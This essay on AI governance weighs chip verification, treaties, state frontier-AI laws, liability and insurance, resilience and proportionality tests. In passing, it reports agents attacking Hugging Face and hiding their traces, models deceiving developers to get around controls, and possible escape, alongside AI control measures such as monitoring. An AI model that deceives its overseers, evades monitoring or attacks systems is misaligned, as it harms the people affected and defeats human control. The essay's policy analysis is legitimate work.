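Better verification could reduce the conflict between enforcement and privacy. Arms inspectors have devices called information barriers, which confirm that a warhead meets the terms of an agreement without exposing its design. Sastry and colleagues describe a similar aim for AI chips, which would report to a regulator only whether a computation followed the rules, possibly as a single yes or no. If this worked, a drug company could prove, without showing anyone its data, that it was not training a forbidden model.

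A cruder method, in which inspectors connect the chips with slow cables, might reveal even less. With the algorithms of 2025, chips had to exchange far more data to train a model than to run one, so slowly connected chips could answer users' questions but could not train a large model efficiently. Inspectors would need to check the cables and would have no reason to read the questions. The MIRI draft also lets inspectors measure power and heat, or rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the owner described it truthfully.

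The technology for reliable remote checks was not ready when Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025. They cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip mechanisms that a capable government could not easily defeat, and they knew of no significant progress in the year since that estimate was published. Weaker mechanisms might take only months. The treaty would need inspectors on site until the stronger ones exist.

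A strict limit would also require inspectors to look at more than training. Scher and colleagues thought that the models of August 2025 were probably not capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running, so their plan focuses on new training. They warned that a model able to automate much of AI research would require more invasive controls. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Slow cables would not stop existing models from designing a better training method. To catch that, inspectors might have to examine what the models were working on, including confidential work for ordinary customers, so waiting has made a strict limit harder to reconcile with privacy.

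### The nuclear precedent

Governments have tried before to control a dangerous technology worldwide. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, asked the United Nations to create an authority that would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic work, starting with the uranium mines. Under his plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could have used its veto to escape punishment for a violation, and the United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first and refused to give up its veto. The plan failed, and the Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949.

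The Baruch Plan failed partly because neither side would give up its protection first. A halt to AI development would face the same difficulty because the leading country would lose its advantage on the first day and depend on inspections that had barely begun. The MIRI draft keeps vetoes, which avoids the quarrel over them but weakens enforcement. Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual path, starting with joint declarations and confidence-building measures.

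Later nuclear controls were less ambitious and more successful. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, countries keep their own reactors, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects them. It monitors over 700 facilities, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. These inspections have not produced a world government, but they also did not stop India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, or North Korea, which left it, from building weapons. The world has survived those failures, but Scher and colleagues believe it could not survive even one such failure with superintelligence. By their reasoning, nuclear inspection is too lenient a model.

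Sastry and colleagues also compare chips with uranium, and find chips easier to control in one respect. Some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company, whereas each of the goods on the main nuclear export list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But chips aren't radioactive, so border guards can't detect them in the same way. The greatest difference is that somebody who steals a trained model's weights has the finished product and can run it on far less hardware than it took to train, while a stolen bomb design still requires uranium or plutonium. The weights fit on a few hard drives, so inspectors could miss the theft even if they watched every chip factory.

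Sastry and colleagues add that nuclear rules developed over decades, mostly in response to crises. Supporters of an early AI treaty are asking governments to act before a crisis, which governments have rarely done.

### A single project instead of a treaty

Some people who doubt that China would honour a treaty want the United States and its allies to build superintelligence first, through a new Manhattan Project. They expect superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, and they would rather a democracy had it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this assumption for the sake of argument and try to show that, if it is true, racing is irrational.

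If superintelligence could defeat any army, including one with nuclear weapons, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might attack its data centres before the project was complete. Strong security would increase this danger, because a rival that could not keep up by stealing the work would have more reason to destroy it. Concentrating the project in a few guarded sites would also make an attack easier, because there would be fewer targets.

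The second danger is losing control of the system. An advantage this large would probably require AI to improve extremely fast, since rivals could keep pace with gradual progress. Such fast improvement would leave the least time to develop safety methods. The third danger is that whoever controlled the system could use it against the democracy it was supposed to defend. A race would make this more likely by requiring secrecy and leaving little time for public oversight.

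Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint if it believes the other will also hold back. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a mutual race is worth 1. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets nothing. With these values, restraint is better for any government that thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to hold back. Much of the disagreement about a race is over how much a country would gain by winning alone. If a government values that at 9 instead of 2, because it is confident of controlling the result, it would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival will hold back.

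Inspections could provide the missing trust. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. A government concerned only with national survival would build it, but would hold back if inspections cut the chance of a secret Chinese project from 20% to 5%.

A weak point in this argument is Katzke and Futerman's claim that inspectors could easily distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI because it would have little connection with the rest of the economy. By 2026, the companies most likely to build such a system were selling its predecessors to the public and training them in the same data centres. A treaty would therefore have to restrain a large industry as well as a secret programme.

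Hadshar has also compared one Western project with several in work for Forethought. Hadshar was unsure whether merging the projects would lengthen the American lead or improve security, but expected it to concentrate power, and tentatively favoured keeping several. Rival developers can expose each other's failures, and a government that doesn't depend on any one of them can regulate them all more easily. Several projects would still race one another, so this argument supports common rules among them as much as competition.

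### The politics of 2026

Export controls already restrict rivals' access to compute, but they do not restrain the country that imposes them. American controls on chips for China may slow a dangerous competitor, but they also block harmless research, because officials cannot reliably see what foreign buyers do with chips and so have to refuse whole countries. Sastry and colleagues note that buyers have responded by smuggling chips, renting computing power and using chips that are not restricted. Over time, the controls also give China a strong reason to build a supply chain without American parts. Controls that gain time now could therefore make a later treaty harder to enforce, because a worldwide register depends on inspectors having only a few manufacturers to watch.

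Support for preparing a slowdown grew inside the AI companies during the summer. In June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, Axios reported. On 28 July, employees of several companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) lists Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among its 1,324 signatories. The signatories warned that automated research might advance AI faster than anyone could understand or control, and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

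According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not ask for a pause, and Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) describes the tools as meant for use if a slowdown ever became necessary. Preparing them early makes sense, since reliable chip mechanisms may take years to develop and an agreement between companies would not bind foreign governments. But tools built for an emergency stay available to later governments with other purposes, as Bostrom admitted about his switched-off surveillance system. A device that can only confirm compliance is much safer to leave in place than one that can shut down any data centre.

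The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a milder approach on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. Its central principle is that humans must always keep control of AI. Under the compact, people should be able to tell when a system is going wrong and intervene, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check their work, and AI should serve the public and be kept from "bad actors". The announcement included no cap on compute, chip register or penalties. Such a compact would concentrate very little power, and its reporting rules could become the first stage of a stronger agreement.

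Even this may be difficult to agree on. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reported that in September all the G20 members backed an American-led position favouring existing regulators over new AI watchdogs. The United States had already rejected attempts by international bodies to take centralised control of AI, as Deccan Herald reported from the G20's Johannesburg summit. Burnham's plan doesn't require a new international regulator, which may help, but somebody would have to choose the independent experts and decide what happens if a developer refuses to admit them.

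Even if governments agreed that humans must always keep control of AI, the experts might be unable to check whether a new model met that condition. Britain's AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

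## Can dispersed safeguards handle the worst risks?

A worldwide cap on AI would protect people only as long as a few governments kept enforcing it. Critics of such caps usually prefer dispersed safeguards, which work through many independent actors. A court can make a company pay for harm, an employee can report a danger, and a hospital can protect its own computers, all without permission from a central authority. If one safeguard fails, the others remain. Defenders of dispersed safeguards still have to explain how these measures would stop an engineered pandemic or a misaligned AI system, and some defenders doubt that they always would.

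### Using the time before a danger spreads

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, describes the underlying choice with two terms from the writer Virginia Postrel. Under stasis, somebody decides what the future should look like and keeps out whatever doesn't fit. Under dynamism, people experiment, compete and criticise one another within a few general rules, and nobody knows the result beforehand. Toner observes that many AI safety proposals lean towards stasis because they let a small group decide which systems may exist. She shares many of the fears behind these proposals but wants protections that keep a society dynamic.

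Toner develops one such protection in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argues that because training keeps getting cheaper, permanently limiting a dangerous ability would be like tracking uranium in a world where bombs needed less and less of it, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough.

Toner would instead use the time between when a dangerous ability first appears in a private model and when it reaches widely available ones, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They can train the operators of power grids, add new detection methods to ordinary security software, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many viruses at once. She accepts briefly delaying the release of open models to lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts would also help by letting preparation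 start sooner.

Suppose hospitals need 18 months to replace vulnerable equipment, and open models catch up with closed ones in six. The hospitals are then exposed for a year. Delaying the open models by three months would cut this to nine months. A forecast nine months before the first dangerous model would instead cut it to three months without restricting anybody, if the hospitals believed it and spent the money.

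Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued for this kind of preparation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). Controls on who may build or use advanced AI become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and they block good uses along with harmful ones.

### Defensive acceleration

Preparation is easier if inventors have already produced good defences. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants inventors to favour technologies that protect people without giving anyone control over them. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues that free societies do best when defence is easy. When attack is easy, people live under constant threat, and somebody can offer protection and then rule them permanently. Better defences would therefore reduce the demand for central control as well as the damage from attacks.

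Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that ends within two months, although only 60% of people follow the basic advice. Pocket testers detect the virus in the air, and most buildings already filter their air. As an illustration, suppose each patient would normally infect three others, and filtering halves that to 1.5. If 60% of people take precautions and therefore infect 60% fewer others, the average falls to 0.96 and the outbreak shrinks. Nobody has to identify the attacker or force the other 40% to cooperate. But if only 50% took precautions, the average would be 1.05 and the outbreak would keep growing.

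*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* objects that this programme relies on a culture that values defence, which people may abandon if their incentives favour something else. For example, a café that installs air filters pays the whole cost, while its customers' families and colleagues share the benefit. Buterin agrees that markets underfund such goods and proposes a method called "deep funding". Jurors compare two projects at a time, because people judge absolute value poorly. In one study, people offered about $80 whether it would save 2,000 birds or 200,000. Competing AI models then extend the jurors' judgments to many more projects. The method could distribute money without a central planner, but somebody would still have to provide it.

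### Resilience and shared power

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks, to become the central one. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which two of them wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines resilience as a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

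Kapoor and Narayanan's best example comes from software security. For years, free programs have found flaws at a scale no person could match, for example by feeding software huge numbers of random inputs. Attackers could use these programs too, but defenders knew their own systems better and gained more from the programs. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to pay for AI-assisted testing of schools, hospitals and power grids, which lack the security staff of technology companies. Against biological attacks, they propose better screening of DNA orders, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and trials in which trusted experts try to defeat these checks. They argue that if a society relies on keeping models scarce, a single discovery that makes training cheaper could remove its main protection, whereas resilience would still help.

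In *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, Danielle Allen, a political theorist at Harvard, and her co-authors argue that governments should do more than reduce risk. They base their proposals on "power-sharing liberalism" and call for large investments in public goods, skilled officials and democracy. Allen's earlier paper with Siddarth, Acemoglu and others, *How AI Fails Us*, warned that pursuing machines that replace people tends to concentrate power in an engineering elite. *The Digital Gorilla* proposes a related design. It treats the most powerful AI systems as a fourth centre of power and gives people, the state and companies ways to check them and each other.

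These ideas would do little to stop an attack next year. They matter more for whether the other safeguards last, since disclosure protects people only if someone can understand what a company discloses and has the power to respond. *The Digital Gorilla* also assumes a democratic state with a market economy, so it offers little guidance on developers in China.

### Three state laws compared

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 turn some of these ideas into legal duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template with closely matching definitions and thresholds. The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, penalties and independent checks.

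| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Who has the full duties | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Large developers, with closely matching thresholds | Large developers, with closely matching thresholds |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, and send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | Much the same as California, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
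| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also requires smaller frontier developers to publish basic facts about each new model. It forbids retaliation against covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for these reports. These employees may be the only people outside management who know that a published framework is misleading. The New York entries are based on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The Illinois penalties come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort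 to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and the reporting deadline comes from Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

The fines are small for companies of this size. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour, and it could save money by skipping $20 million of safety work and paying a $1 million fine. Bad publicity or a lost government contract might cost it much more. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

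That second change could hide important warnings. Under SB 53, a developer that loses control of a model must report it as a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured. The developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) counts hundreds of OpenAI agents in the July attack on Hugging Face. No one was hurt, and it is debatable whether the agents deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes, so SB 53 may not have required a report on the year's most prominent AI safety incident.

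There is little public evidence on compliance so far. Only California's law was in force in 2026, and its incident reports are exempt from public records requests. The state must begin publishing anonymised yearly summaries by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. A published framework is weak evidence that the law has changed anything, because the legislature found that the major developers were already publishing them voluntarily.

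The law firm Akerman notes that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. Illinois's auditors will check this by comparing a company's conduct with its stated protocols, so a company that promised little could pass easily.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed the computing threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The threshold can still miss capable models trained with less computation. DeepSeek-V3, for example, used about a thirtieth of the threshold amount.

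### When a company cannot pay for the harm

Liability adds a financial reason to be careful without requiring legislators to predict how harm will happen. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers of the most expensive models liable if they took too little care. Buterin points out that its main threshold, a training cost of over $100 million, looked dated soon afterward, when DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), SB 53 contains no comparable liability for harm.

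Buterin would place liability first on users, because they decide what a model does and because customers who fear lawsuits will demand products they can control. But many users could never pay for a disaster, so he also accepts that the companies that build models or offer them as a service should be liable. He suggests extending liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI system takes over during an attack. This would give every data centre and laboratory a reason to improve its security, though it could also bankrupt a victim of the attack, such as a hospital.

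Because a company can't pay more than it owns, liability also gives it too little reason to spend money on safety. Suppose a company worth $50 billion takes a 0.1% risk of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $50 million. A $200 million safety measure that halved the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the company only $25 million, so a company that cared only about money would not buy it.

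A law could require the company to buy insurance before releasing the model. If a policy covered the other $950 billion, a fair premium would be about $950 million, and halving the risk would cut it by $475 million. The company would then gain from the safety measure. But an insurer also can't pay more than it owns, and $950 billion is far too much for one policy. With $100 billion of cover, halving the risk would save the company $75 million in total, which is still less than the measure costs.

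Compulsory insurance could spread supervision among many insurers, which lose money when they misjudge a risk. American nuclear law uses a version of this approach, requiring reactor operators to buy insurance and contribute to a common pool after a serious accident. But the law also caps what operators owe, so the public bears any losses above that limit.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. Suppose there are 100 of these near misses for every catastrophe, so the company in the example has a 10% chance of a near miss. An award of $9.5 billion for each near miss would add $950 million to the company's expected loss, which would close the gap, and the company could afford to pay it. If there were only ten near misses per catastrophe, the award would have to be $95 billion, more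 than the company is worth.

Liability for near misses therefore works best for dangers that give many warnings, as cyberattacks often do. An engineered pandemic might give none. Large awards could also encourage concealment, because a company that expects to pay $9.5 billion has a strong incentive to hide the accident from regulators. A discount for prompt reporting would reduce this incentive but also weaken the deterrent.

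### Attacks that outpace defence

Experience with open models suggests that well-run organisations can often keep up with new hacking tools while weaker ones fall behind. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI agents may soon upset the balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity. They are more confident about biology, where an attacker must still obtain materials, use specialised equipment and have practical skill. Defenders can obstruct each step without knowing whether AI helped with the planning.

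If an attacker has to pass three independent checks that each stop 80% of attempts, only 0.8% of attempts succeed. But if one DNA supplier in fifty doesn't screen its orders, a careful attacker will find that supplier and face only two checks, which raises the success rate to 4%. Over 25 serious attempts, the average number of successes rises from 0.2 to 1. That is far too high when a single success could kill millions, so dispersed defences need to be very good as well as numerous. According to *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, AI developers and government testing institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern.

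### Misaligned systems

A fine can change a company's behavior but not a misaligned AI system's, because the system has no money to lose. If such a system escaped, the damage could spread beyond one company or country. Toner says her argument concerns misuse by people. She is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against misaligned AI, because societies have long experience with people misusing powerful tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

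Kapoor and Narayanan reply that developers can limit the harm an agent does even if its goals are wrong. This approach, called AI control, includes restricting an agent's internet access and monitoring its actions. They believe that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. They also want standards for how companies organise their safety work, and want policymakers to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. They find recent incidents reassuring in one respect, because the misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and poor at hiding their traces.

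This reassurance is weaker than it looks because people know only about the incidents that agents failed to hide. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and that they underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking. The mistake about precautions matters more for their position, because dispersed safeguards depend on many organisations being careful without being ordered to.

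### Change faster than courts and elections

OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the Age of AI* calls speed the critical difference between AI and earlier technologies, because societies often had generations to adapt to the earlier ones. The foundation is connected to OpenAI, which helps set that speed, but the deadlines in state laws support its point. California's first summary of incidents is due about fifteen months after the governor signed the law, and Illinois's audits start about eighteen months after signing. GLM-5.3 reproduced an ability only five months after Anthropic first announced it in Mythos Preview. A yearly audit may often examine a model that the company has already replaced.

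Kapoor and colleagues answer such worries by arguing that the slow pace at which people and organisations change limits how fast AI can transform society. The argument is persuasive for employment or medicine. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, however, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker need not wait for any organisation to adopt AI. A hospital has to wait for its budget, suppliers and staff, so institutional slowness can delay its defences without slowing attackers.

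Some dispersed safeguards work quickly. A clear liability rule affects a company's decisions before any case reaches court, and an air filter already running needs no new law when a virus appears. But people have to set up these protections before a crisis. Toner concedes that if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic disruption and a risk of losing control of AI, she would not like humanity's chances.

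### Where dispersed safeguards need central power

How much central power a safeguard needs depends on how separate efforts combine. Only one laboratory has to succeed for the world to have a vaccine, so many independent attempts help and nobody needs to direct them. Air filters help in proportion to how many people install them. DNA screening is only as good as its least careful supplier, so it needs a rule that binds every supplier and an authority that can punish violators. The same is true of controls on releasing AI model weights, because nobody can recall the weights after even one careless release.

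Defenders of resilience still see a role for government. Kapoor and Narayanan want legislatures to fund resilience, and agencies to run early warning systems and share information quickly. They doubt that the US federal government is good at such work, and think this partly explains the appeal of emergency action, which a president can take alone. The UK AISI already studies the risks AI poses to society and makes grants to address them.

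The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) argues more broadly that individual rights and the rule of law have historically depended on strong central governments. Switzerland, which ranks among the freest countries, gives its regions great autonomy but still has effective institutions. In Afghanistan, a weak state gave the Taliban a chance to supply order. A government too weak to enforce a court judgment could not make liability work.

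Supporters of central control think the argument for dispersed safeguards leaves out the worst case. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that anyone who refuses to restrain AI development must accept that "our plan is to die" if survival turns out to require restraint. It favours building the ability to slow down before anyone knows whether it will be needed.

Buterin partly agrees. If liability proved too weak, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips, but not consumer ones, would stop working unless three international bodies approved them every week, and at least one of those bodies would have no military ties. Each weekly approval would cover every chip, so no government could stop its rivals' machines while keeping its own running. Exemptions would be much easier to make under a legal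 ban, and Buterin expects governments to exempt their armed forces from ordinary safety rules.

As with other chip locks, each signatory would hold a veto, and a halt would be more disruptive now than when he proposed it in January 2025. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to US critical infrastructure faster than anyone can guard against the risks. Governments would need to exempt essential services from a pause or make sure those services could run without AI. Exemptions would give armies and favoured companies something to lobby for, and operators would need years to prepare backup systems.

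## How can one judge whether a particular restriction is justified?

California's reporting duties and Buterin's plan for switching off most of the world's AI chips are both safety measures, but a good argument for one may not support the other. Constitutional courts in many countries judge restrictions on liberty one at a time, using a test called proportionality. Anyone weighing an AI law can use the same test as a checklist.

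### The four steps of proportionality

Once somebody shows that a law limits a right, the government has to satisfy the court on four points:

1. Legitimate aim: the law pursues a goal that a government may properly pursue.
2. Suitability: the law actually helps to achieve that goal.
3. Necessity: nothing that restricts the right less would achieve the goal as well.
4. Balance: the burden on the people affected is not out of proportion to the benefit.

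A law must pass every step to be justified. *Balancing in Constitutional Adjudication readings* describes a German version that has three steps because it treats aim and suitability together. Hong Kong's courts have used all four steps since a 2016 dispute between a property developer and a planning board, according to CLIC's *Proportionality as applied in constitutional challenges*.

Each step needs different evidence. Suppose a government bans downloadable models to prevent biological attacks, which is plainly a legitimate aim. To show that the ban is suitable, it might cite an experiment in which novices with such a model got further than novices with a search engine. To show that the ban is necessary, it would have to compare it with milder rules, such as requiring developers to remove dangerous texts from the training data. The court would weigh the expected benefit against the loss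 to researchers and companies only at the last step. A badly designed measure can therefore fail before anyone has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

Strict scrutiny is the American counterpart to the proportionality test. Its narrow tailoring requirement roughly covers suitability and necessity, but it has no separate balancing step. Most business regulation is not subject to strict scrutiny and needs only a rational basis, so courts would examine a chip rule much less closely than a limit on what models may output, even if the chip rule burdened people more.

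How much proof a court demands also depends on the subject. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, because the state bore the risk of uncertainty and had not shown that the games caused harm. A year earlier it had upheld a ban on advising foreign terrorist groups, even about peaceful methods, accepting the government's prediction that such advice would help the groups' violent work. Judges could treat an AI law either way, depending on whether they saw it as a matter of speech or of national security.

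Some security laws are exempt from the test. In 2021 Hong Kong's highest court held that it could not strike down any part of the national security law that Beijing had imposed the year before.

### Who bears the burden of proof?

A legal test needs a rule for which side loses when the evidence is unclear, as it usually is for an AI catastrophe. Friedman (2026) argues in *Freedom First* that people who want to restrict freedom must show that the restriction is necessary, narrowly tailored and unlikely to create the concentrations of power it is supposed to prevent. He opposes licensing AI before release and would rely on existing laws against fraud, discrimination and defamation. Those laws mostly apply after harm has occurred, so they are poorly suited to preventing a pandemic.

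The best argument for Friedman's position doesn't depend on those laws. People can imagine any number of disasters, so if a plausible story were enough to justify a restriction, officials could restrict almost anything, and they would often have their own reasons for wanting to. The harm from restrictions is also hard to see, since nobody sees the medicine that a forbidden model would have helped to discover.

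The opposing view is that a company releasing a dangerous model goes beyond using its own freedom, because it exposes other people to a risk they never accepted. On this view, the burden of proof should fall on the developer, just as the manufacturer of a new airliner has to show that it is safe and passengers don't have to prove that it will crash. An AI developer also holds most of the evidence about its model, so a rule that makes outsiders prove the danger gives the developer a reason not to look for it. With ordinary products a court can order compensation after the harm, but a large enough catastrophe might leave no court and nobody to compensate.

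This principle also applies to people who propose strict controls. A worldwide authority would expose everyone to some risk of permanent tyranny, so its supporters would have to show that this risk was acceptable.

The standard of proof matters as much as who has to meet it. Suppose that wrongly blocking a safe model costs society $10 billion and wrongly releasing a dangerous one costs $1 trillion. Blocking is better whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 1%. If officials had to prove that danger was more likely than not, they would have to let through a model with a 40% chance of being dangerous. If developers had to prove that there was no risk, a one-in-a-million chance of danger would be enough to block a model.

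A more sensible rule would divide the burden. The government would identify a specific danger and a credible route to it, and the developer would have to test its model for that danger. If the results were bad, the government would still have to justify its remedy, with stronger proof for a harsher or longer one. American courts do something similar in job discrimination cases, where an employee first shows grounds for suspicion and the employer then has to give its reasons.

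Doing too little can also lead to a loss of freedom later. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court found the country's climate law partly unconstitutional because it put off so many emissions cuts until after 2030 that drastic restrictions might then be needed. A weak AI law could have the same defect if the first serious disaster led to emergency rule. But the German judges could rely on scientists' estimates of how much carbon the country could still emit, and there is nothing comparable for AI.

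### How much weight can estimates of catastrophe bear?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that such estimates should carry almost no weight in policy, because a democratic state should not limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from the records of similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of small impacts, but no theory of that kind covers AI. Counting the deaths AI has caused so far would not help either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that such a count describes present technology, not the future systems that people fear.

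Forecasters must rely on personal judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on ordinary predictions, spent months trying to persuade one another. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

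Track records can't show which of them is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true odds of every event, but one never reports a chance below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure that the better forecaster scored higher, and under another, about a trillion. So someone who habitually reports one-in-a-million risks as 1% could never be found out from their track record.

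An essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil concludes that governments should choose policies that would help even if the risk from AI were negligible, and should reject restrictions on AI development, which it argues would probably increase the risk. Aryeh Englander objected in a comment on the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would increase it.

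Englander is right that refusing to act also relies on an estimate. Suppose a measure costs $5 billion and the disaster it addresses would cost $10 trillion. Someone who rejects the measure as too expensive must believe that it lowers the chance of disaster by less than 0.05 percentage points. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that stating beliefs as probabilities lets others hold people accountable for their predictions about AI progress. This is a good reason to publish forecasts, but it applies much less to forecasts of extinction, because nobody could score them afterwards.

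A more serious difficulty is that policymakers need to know how much a measure would change the risk. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that a single estimate of the chance of doom doesn't provide this. Such an estimate already includes a guess about what developers and governments will do, and there is no clear baseline in which they do nothing. Weighing AI catastrophe against tyranny also requires comparing how much a measure would change each risk, rather than how large each risk is.

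Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when one did. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found the same pattern. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

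These results weaken the 2024 essay's suggestion that anyone who trusts such estimates at all should prefer the superforecasters', but they don't show that the experts' higher figure is right. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and that accuracy had no significant correlation with beliefs about existential risk. Someone can also underestimate how fast AI improves without underestimating how likely it is to kill everyone.

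AI itself may produce better forecasts. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. It is still unclear how well they do on conditional questions, which are about what would happen if some other event occurred. Legislatures need answers to conditional questions to know what will happen if they pass a law.

Even estimates this rough can show whether the case for a policy depends on which estimate is right. Suppose a strict measure would halve the chance of extinction but add 0.5 percentage points to the chance of permanent tyranny, and suppose the two outcomes are equally bad. The measure is clearly worthwhile on the median expert's estimate, which implies a 1.5-point reduction in extinction risk, but does more harm than good on the median superforecaster's, which implies a reduction of only 0.19 points.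 A mild measure that reduced extinction risk by only one hundredth of its value, but added just 0.001 points of tyranny risk, would be worthwhile on both estimates.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) breaks a catastrophe into stages instead of giving it a single probability: a hazard has real effects, the effects spread, attempts to stop them fail, civilisation suffers a disaster, and recovery fails. Each stage needs its own evidence, so proving that AI could cause severe disruption does not prove that it could cause extinction. Supporters of a measure can then say which stage it would block and defend that claim. Blocking one route may leave others open, so the method is better for judging particular measures than for estimating the total danger.

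### Triggers tied to capabilities

Since some decisions about AI will be wrong, a law should also limit the damage it does if it is mistaken. One way is to make a restriction apply only after a test shows that a model can do something specific, such as guide novices through most of the steps of making a pathogen. People who disagree about how AI will develop can agree on such a rule in advance. A sceptic who expects no model to show that ability should expect the rule to restrict very little.

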